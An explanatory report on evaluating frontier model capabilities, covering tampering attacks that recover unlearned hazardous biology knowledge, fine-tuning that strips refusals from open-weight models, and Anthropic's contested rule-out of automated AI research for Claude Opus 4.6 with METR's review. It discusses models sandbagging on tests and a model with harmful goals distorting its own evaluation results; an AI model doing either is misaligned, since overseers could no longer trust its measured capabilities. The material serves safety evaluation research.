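In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, making 65 models. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so guessing scores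 about 0.25.

They then tried to bring the knowledge back in eleven ways. Five added text to the input that might raise the score. The other six altered the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives the results for the original model and for the best version from three of the methods.

| Model | Score before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
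|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model to imitate ignorance of the subject. It cut the score by 0.46. The best input attack recovered 0.14 of that, or 30%, and tampering recovered all of it. Representation rerouting (RR), also called circuit-breaking, cut the score by 0.44. The best input attack recovered 5% of that, and tampering recovered 91%.

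The RR model scored 0.28, barely better than guessing, and had kept nearly all its general ability. It also scored highest of the eight methods, 0.96 out of 1, on a measure that rewards forgetting and penalises damage to other abilities. Tampering brought both the RR and ELM models close to their original scores, though an evaluator who tried only input attacks would have concluded that RR had removed the knowledge and ELM had merely hidden it. Le and colleagues, by contrast, had recovered at most 19% of the gap by fine-tuning a circuit-broken model, so a method's resistance in one experiment is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

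The TAR method, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, resisted attack much better but badly damaged the model. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently. A model this damaged would fail most tests even if it still contained the knowledge being tested. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else.

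The successful attacks took little effort. According to the text of Che and colleagues' paper, no fine-tuning run used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, but the paper's list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. Even the larger figures are tiny compared with the training that produced the model.

### Testing beyond the expected load

Structural engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect, and Che and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Most users of a closed model can only send it prompts, so an evaluator who changes its weights puts it under more stress than those users can. If changing the weights doesn't recover the knowledge, a prompt is less likely to recover it.

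To test this reasoning, the researchers treated their input attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that the researchers outside the institute could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a conservative estimate, overstating what a prompt could bring out.

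This pattern in the data is not guaranteed to hold. Fine-tuning is not simply a stronger form of prompting, so a model that withstands fine-tuning may still give way to a prompt. In principle, the best possible change to the weights should do at least as well as the best prompt, since an attacker could train the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. In practice, an evaluator finds only the changes that a few short training runs reach. The original Llama model is an exception to the pattern, because the best prompt raised its score to 0.75 and the best tampering only to 0.71.

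The sample also limits the conclusion. Even if the 65 models were independent cases, five exceptions would mean the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 15.5%, at 95% confidence. The models are far from independent, since they all descend from one Llama model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. The pattern also held less well across tests, as success in tampering on WMDP-Bio did not strongly predict the models' results on the institute's own biology evaluation.

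### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning is ambiguous, because fine-tuning can teach a model new information as well as bring out what it already knew. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* how easily an evaluator could confuse the two. Their test questions were about invented authors and were written after the model's release, so the model could not have known the answers. Training it on questions about some of these authors still raised its score on questions about the others, evidently because the questions contained patterns that made the answers easier to guess.

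Prompts can also carry information. One attack adds 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which can encode about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions need about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the prompt has room for the answers, and the researchers who used the attack optimised their prompt on fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues took a small model and a copy of it that had memorised the test, and optimised a prompt on the copy. When they gave that prompt to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

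The simplest control is to fine-tune on material that does not contain the answers, as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) does in its tests. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's score fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after training on five samples from outside the material it was supposed to forget. In the tests by Che and colleagues, a single training step on 64 examples of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text could hardly have taught a model that much about a hazardous subject.

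A stricter control is to train on some facts and test on others that nobody could infer from them. Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. On facts from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. A model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out group after this retraining, compared with 25% for guessing, so the retraining itself taught very little about the held-out facts.

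Deeb and Roger also checked that their method could find hidden facts. They made a model hide certain birthdays while freezing the layers that stored them, and retraining raised its accuracy on those birthdays from 35% to 83%. However, the method could miss facts that a model hid separately from one another. It is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, because practice in one part helps with the rest.

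Evaluators should also vary the answer format. After one input attack, a model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues scored it by the answer letter it favoured, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning also recovered more of the removed knowledge on the letter measure than on a measure based on the text of the answers. Che and colleagues relied on multiple-choice scores, so their figures may overstate what the tampered models could explain in their own words.

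### Models that never learned

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents, with no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology.

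Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking in models that had seen the unfiltered data, but did not change the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology. This would be expected if the text could restore access to stored knowledge but contained too little of the subject to teach it. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood.

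Even for these models, the scores needed careful interpretation. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors, the scores often rose, even though false documents should not teach true answers. They suspect that the models had instead become better at exploiting clues in the questions.

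The filtered models lacked the knowledge in their weights, but they used it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that cannot answer these questions on its own may therefore be able to answer them with a search tool. Circuit-breaking made it harder for models to use the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that a different attack might well do better, so their results give only a lower bound on the worst case.

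### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Tampering is an immediate threat to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored how fully a model helped with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model exceeded 0.74 after at least one attack, while losing no more than 10% of its score on a general test. This limit was necessary because the tampering that makes a model most compliant can also make it less capable. Without the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

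These results concern lost refusals rather than recovered knowledge, but they also show that a safeguard's apparent success depends strongly on how much effort goes into the attack. After a weak attack on one model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. After a strong attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defence.

OpenAI made a much more expensive attempt with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to perform as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser and on hacking exercises using a terminal.

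Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. Hacking scores hardly changed, and the model completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. On average, the altered model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold in both.

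Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. One comparison suggests that more biology data might not have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This need not conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' results, because halving a dataset can leave many documents that mention the same fact, whereas their filter aimed to remove all such documents.

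### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation is complete. In one benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind. With better scaffolding from a later project, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might acquire a missing skill from material in its prompt.

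Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Josh Clymer, argues that tests can set an upper bound under certain conditions. The evaluator replaces the people or the model that might cause harm with a substitute at least as dangerous. If the substitute cannot reach a dangerous level of performance, the original should not be able to either.

When the danger is human misuse, the argument assumes that the testers are at least as able as the attackers. Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it represents. The tests give an upper bound on what attackers could achieve only while conditions stay the same, and training and scaffolding methods improve. A developer that keeps its model's weights secure can repeat the tests and respond to what it finds, but it cannot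 recall weights it has published. Clymer also doubts that any developer could find testers to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss is therefore much better evidence about attackers using 2025 methods than about attackers using later ones.

If the model itself might underperform in testing and do better in use, the developer must also show either that such sandbagging is unlikely or that training has removed it. Showing that training has removed it takes three further premises.

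| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to sandbag | A capable model might underperform on only the few tests that matter most |
| A model that sandbags on the test would also do so in training | If the developer splits ten tasks evenly between training and testing, the model may sandbag on one that appears only in the test |
| The training signal penalises underperformance | People may be unable to demonstrate, or even recognise, the best the model can do |
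| Training removes the underperformance it penalises | There may be too few demonstrations, rare sandbagging may barely affect the training score, or the model may avoid trying the strategies that training would reward |

Clymer expects sandbagging to be fairly easy to train away, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and Taylor and colleagues' success with single demonstrations supports this. Tests on planted abilities could add some support. Clymer also thought that the models of the time were probably not capable of targeted sandbagging, but a developer would have to establish that again for each new generation of models.

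The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short, but they accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Clymer claims to bound only a model's score on a stated measure in a stated setting, not everything it could ever do. The GPT-4 Turbo example refutes any unconditional bound and shows how badly evaluators can misjudge whether they are as able as the model's later users.

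Researchers differ more over AI systems that act on their own. An evaluator then has to draw out nearly everything the model can do, because the model may know how to use abilities that no person has found. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *Declare and Justify* that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming that an evaluator has done this. Clymer considers it an empirical question but acknowledges that the evidence becomes harder to get as models surpass people. A conditional bound is therefore most defensible for misuse of a model whose weights the developer controls, and weakest for an autonomous model that is better at the task than its evaluators, because they can neither demonstrate good performance nor reliably recognise it.

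### How much elicitation is enough

Published standards mostly define the required testing effort by what an attacker could do. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says developers of open-weight models should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match what realistic misusers could achieve and the tools and scaffolding the model is expected to have in use.

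For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators should outperform the attacker. Only matching the attacker is a lower standard, and it leaves no safety margin of the kind structural engineers use. If outsiders can only send prompts, an evaluator can gain a margin by fine-tuning the model. With open weights, attackers can fine-tune it too, so the margin has to come from more money, better data or greater skill. An evaluator with a computing budget of millions of dollars can far outspend most small groups, but a state could match that budget.

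Attackers may be limited more by data than by computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Good training material on a hazardous subject is harder to obtain, and even the comparatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An evaluator who can afford expert-written data may therefore gain a larger margin over attackers by using it than by training for longer.

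Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development of high-risk systems would stop if the justifications were not convincing. Clymer would let companies that want to keep risk low use simpler approximations for now, as long as the companies explain them clearly and have good reasons for them.

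## The judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 after judging that the model could not do the job of a junior AI researcher. The company had built tests to support such judgements, but the model passed most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, later reviewed the argument and published its objections.

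### Ruling out a job by testing parts of it

At the time, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, a model crosses it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company who works entirely remotely. Testing a whole job is difficult, so Anthropic tested parts of it. One suite contained scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that an entry-level researcher could do most of them, so a model that could not do them could not replace such a researcher.

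If the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, a low score is evidence that it cannot do the job, but a high score does not show that it can, because the job involves much more than the tests. Tests are saturated when models score too high for the results to separate them or to support a claim of inability.

The evaluations saturated gradually. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the suite of research projects, just above the threshold of 0.6, and ruling out that it could automate AI research had also required careful judgement. Opus 4.6 crossed most of the remaining thresholds.

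| Test | Line | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental scaffolding |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Building scaffolding for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 (not crossed) |
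| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% (not crossed) |
| Fixing real software, hard problems | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 (not crossed) |

The software-fixing test belonged to a lower threshold, for engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The other two failures could have helped rule out the capability only if every entry-level researcher had to be able to do those tasks. Anthropic did not argue this, and it would have been hard to argue, since Anthropic estimated that the complex compiler cases represented 40 hours of human work. Instead, it decided that the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the capability.

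The first row of the table also contains a measured elicitation gap. Anthropic estimated that an expert needs about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. Changing the scaffolding therefore raised the model's best result from just under a day of expert work to more than a week. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools might be limiting performance more than the model itself. It described its position as a "gray zone" and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold.

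Anthropic had similar trouble ruling out CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons such as biological ones. Opus 4.6 was the company's first model to cross the lower limits on all six of its short computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another test. Anthropic based the rule-out more on trials with people. In one, experts used the model to work out a difficult virology procedure, and their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but after consulting experts it lowered that figure to 1.8. The result was above both figures, so the change did not affect the verdict, but a lower figure makes it easier to rule a model out. Anthropic wrote that the rule-out was less clear than it would like, partly because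 its understanding of possible attackers and the abilities they would need was limited. It warned that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible".

### Sixteen answers in place of a test

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

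Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

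Anthropic preferred a survey because it thought that measuring a model's effects on real work could eventually be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks, and it called the survey an initial, qualitative step in that direction. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included other staff because heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people with little experience of a model find it hard to judge what it can do.

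The staff also said that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, struggled to revise its plans, and lost track of context in large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some human help. Anthropic also examined how employees used its coding tool and found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Failures like these are better evidence than a general opinion because other people can check them. However, they occurred with the existing tools, while the survey question allowed for three months of improvements.

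Anthropic also limited the damage that wrongly ruling out the threshold could do. In its log of policy changes, it acknowledges that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report was one of the main precautions that crossing the threshold would have required.

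### What METR accepted and what it did not

The survey also became the main support for a much broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The report considers the danger that AI could automate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, which might upset the balance of power between countries. It rates the risk of such a catastrophe as very low because of the limits of Opus 4.6.

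METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but not with the argument for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate to establish such a low risk. METR rated four of its objections as significant, meaning that each introduced real uncertainty without overturning Anthropic's conclusion.

Two of the four concern the survey. The lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. However many staff chose it, that answer could not show that the probability was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because its own trials with software developers had made it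 sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

The other two concern the inference from the survey to the risk. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every other field. METR thought this was probably right, since AI companies' models may well automate AI research first, but it wanted an explicit argument, ideally with data comparing several fields. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous before it fully automates research. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

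METR also listed several minor problems. The sample of sixteen people was small. Staff could read in the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only employees whose answers implied a high risk received follow-up messages, which could have pressured them to change their minds. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

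The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, as METR (2026) explains in the summary of its original review. One of the five employees never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR considered it inaccurate to say that none of the participants believed the threshold had been met. The accurate result is that, after follow-up, 15 participants answered "below 50%" and one did not directly answer.

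METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements in the survey question. The added word matters because some staff thought that Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, so the negative answers apply only to modest improvements. METR prepared a second version of its review that assumed both corrections, and its other objections remained.

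METR was not a fully independent critic. It saw non-public material under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reports that it made no redactions.

### What the survey could have missed

The threshold served as the specification, but it was much looser than a ticket machine's price list. Nobody had listed the tasks that make up an entry-level researcher's job or said how well a replacement must do them. The survey question also added a three-month period, an amount of improvement and a 50% probability to the specification. Two people could agree about everything the model had done and still disagree about whether it met the threshold, as at least some of the five seem to have done.

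Without a list of tasks, Anthropic also could not calculate what share of them the survey covered. It tried to include staff from different kinds of work, which is a sensible substitute, but 16 people can represent only some of the company's research and none of the work in energy or weapons laboratories. The survey was weak even as an opinion poll. If 15 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, up to 18% of the workforce could still disagree, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to how many employees hold an opinion, which could be wrong even if they all share it.

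The test relied on the employees' own judgement, and Anthropic rechecked only the positive answers, which could lower the number of positives but not raise it. Some of the 11 employees who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder job than the one in the policy, but nobody contacted them to find out.

The survey also had no known sensitivity. To measure it, Anthropic would have needed to ask staff the same question about a model that could do the job, and no such model existed. Researchers can plant a hidden skill in a small model, but they cannot build a working AI researcher to test a survey. Anthropic could have run a partial check by asking staff to predict which of a hundred real research tasks Opus 4.6 would complete with improved tools, and then running the tasks. Frequent errors would have been a reason to distrust their forecasts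 about the whole job.

Unlike the survey, the fixed tests also depended on software that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug, often under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could have used that access to distort its own results. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it had found no sign of such goals, but said it was developing ways to reduce the risk.

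### What months of public use can show

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had its own estimates of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. It also noted that after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science.

One great advantage of public use over a test is that thousands of skilled users apply their own tools, data and budgets to far more tasks than an evaluator could. Many of them would profit from automating research, so they put a lot of effort into elicitation without anyone having to organise it. If evaluators worry that their scaffolding is too weak, the failure of so many others to do better is some evidence that it isn't.

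A lack of reported successes is informative only if a success would probably have become known. Suppose the model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and nobody falsely reports a success. If there is an 80% chance that a real success would have become public by now, the lack of reports lowers the probability of the capability from 50% to 17%. If that chance is only 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. Full automation of a scientific field would be hard to hide, but a company might well not disclose that its research had become 50% faster. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence against the partial automation that METR thought Anthropic had neglected.

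Safeguards make the evidence harder to interpret in some fields. Anthropic ran filters on Opus 4.6 that block help with biological weapons, so a lack of reported successes in that area could reflect the filters instead of the model's limits. Most importantly, evidence from public use arrives only after release. It could reassure METR in the spring, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding in February, and it does not help with the next model. METR's conclusion explicitly covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, not the stronger Mythos Preview.

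### A different threshold

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6. The new policy replaces AI Safety Levels, each of which had a fixed list of precautions, with a recommendation that developers whose models cross a threshold make a strong argument that the models are safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties would ideally decide.

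The thresholds themselves are still binary. A model crosses the one for automated research if either of two conditions holds:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress is happening, or is about to happen, at twice the normal rate, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

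"Twice the normal rate" means making two years of normal progress in one year. If bigger computers and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress.

The first condition is much easier to rule out than the old threshold, because a model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would not meet it. A model below the new threshold might therefore still have met the old one. The second condition covers the partial automation that concerned METR. The February version of the policy also mentioned dramatic acceleration, but Anthropic's argument in the Risk Report was mainly about full automation. Anthropic's only direct evidence about acceleration was a set of plots suggesting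 steady progress, and it had low confidence in them.

The second condition is hard to measure because a company could also speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more computers, and because a trend becomes clear only after several models. METR had recommended tracking earlier signs, such as research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

### Ruling out one model by comparison with another

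For some later models, Anthropic avoided the problem by relying on a previous rule-out:

```
A stronger model does not cross the threshold.
The new model is no more capable than the stronger one.
Therefore the new model does not cross the threshold.
```

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic places the model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in ability and concludes that the model does not change the earlier assessment of automated research. The company used the same argument for biological and chemical weapons, so it ran only automated tests in that area and skipped the expensive trials that involve people. Anthropic later made a similar comparison between Claude Opus 5 and the stronger Mythos 5.

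The argument is valid and saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the first rule-out carries over to the second. It also assumes that a model weaker overall is weaker at everything that matters. The biology results mostly fit this assumption. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on 16 of the 21 measures that Anthropic published for both models, the same on three and higher on two. One of those two was part of a DNA design test, where Opus 4.8 scored much higher (0.457 against 0.088), although Anthropic has since questioned how much that test reveals about real ability.

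The choice of tests is a more serious weakness. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research because of its limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, but the automated tests compare the models mainly on narrower skills. Somebody still needs to check that the new model shares these limitations, and the trials with people are the natural place to do that.

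### Falling confidence in later assessments

Comparing a model with its predecessors does not help to show that it lacks a capability if it is stronger than all of them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered such a model, known only as Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. To show that such a model cannot do research, an evaluator therefore has to rely more on evidence that is harder to check, such as staff opinions and estimates of the pace of progress. Webull reports that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster,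 but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. This is compatible with the August estimate. If writing code took 40% of the effort in a research project and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. But the August estimate fits less well with the February survey, in which the median employee thought that Opus 4.6 had already doubled their productivity. Either staff had overestimated the effect, as METR had feared, or large gains for individuals led to smaller gains for the company. In both cases, asking people about their own work is a poor way to measure how close a company is to a doubling of progress.

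The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, applies the revised policy. Anthropic judges that the model does not cross the threshold for automated research, because the company saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI and because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the more senior ones. METR tested the model, and its findings were consistent with this assessment.

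Anthropic's conclusion that the model lacked the relevant biological capability was harder to defend. By then, the threshold was whether a model could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In a harmless exercise about protecting crops from disease, five teams used the model, and the two that included specialists scored slightly higher than the three made up of general biologists. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that general biologists could largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, though specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few to settle the question. Anthropic still judged that the model was below the threshold, "with some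 uncertainty", because it rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic kept its extra restrictions on biology research.
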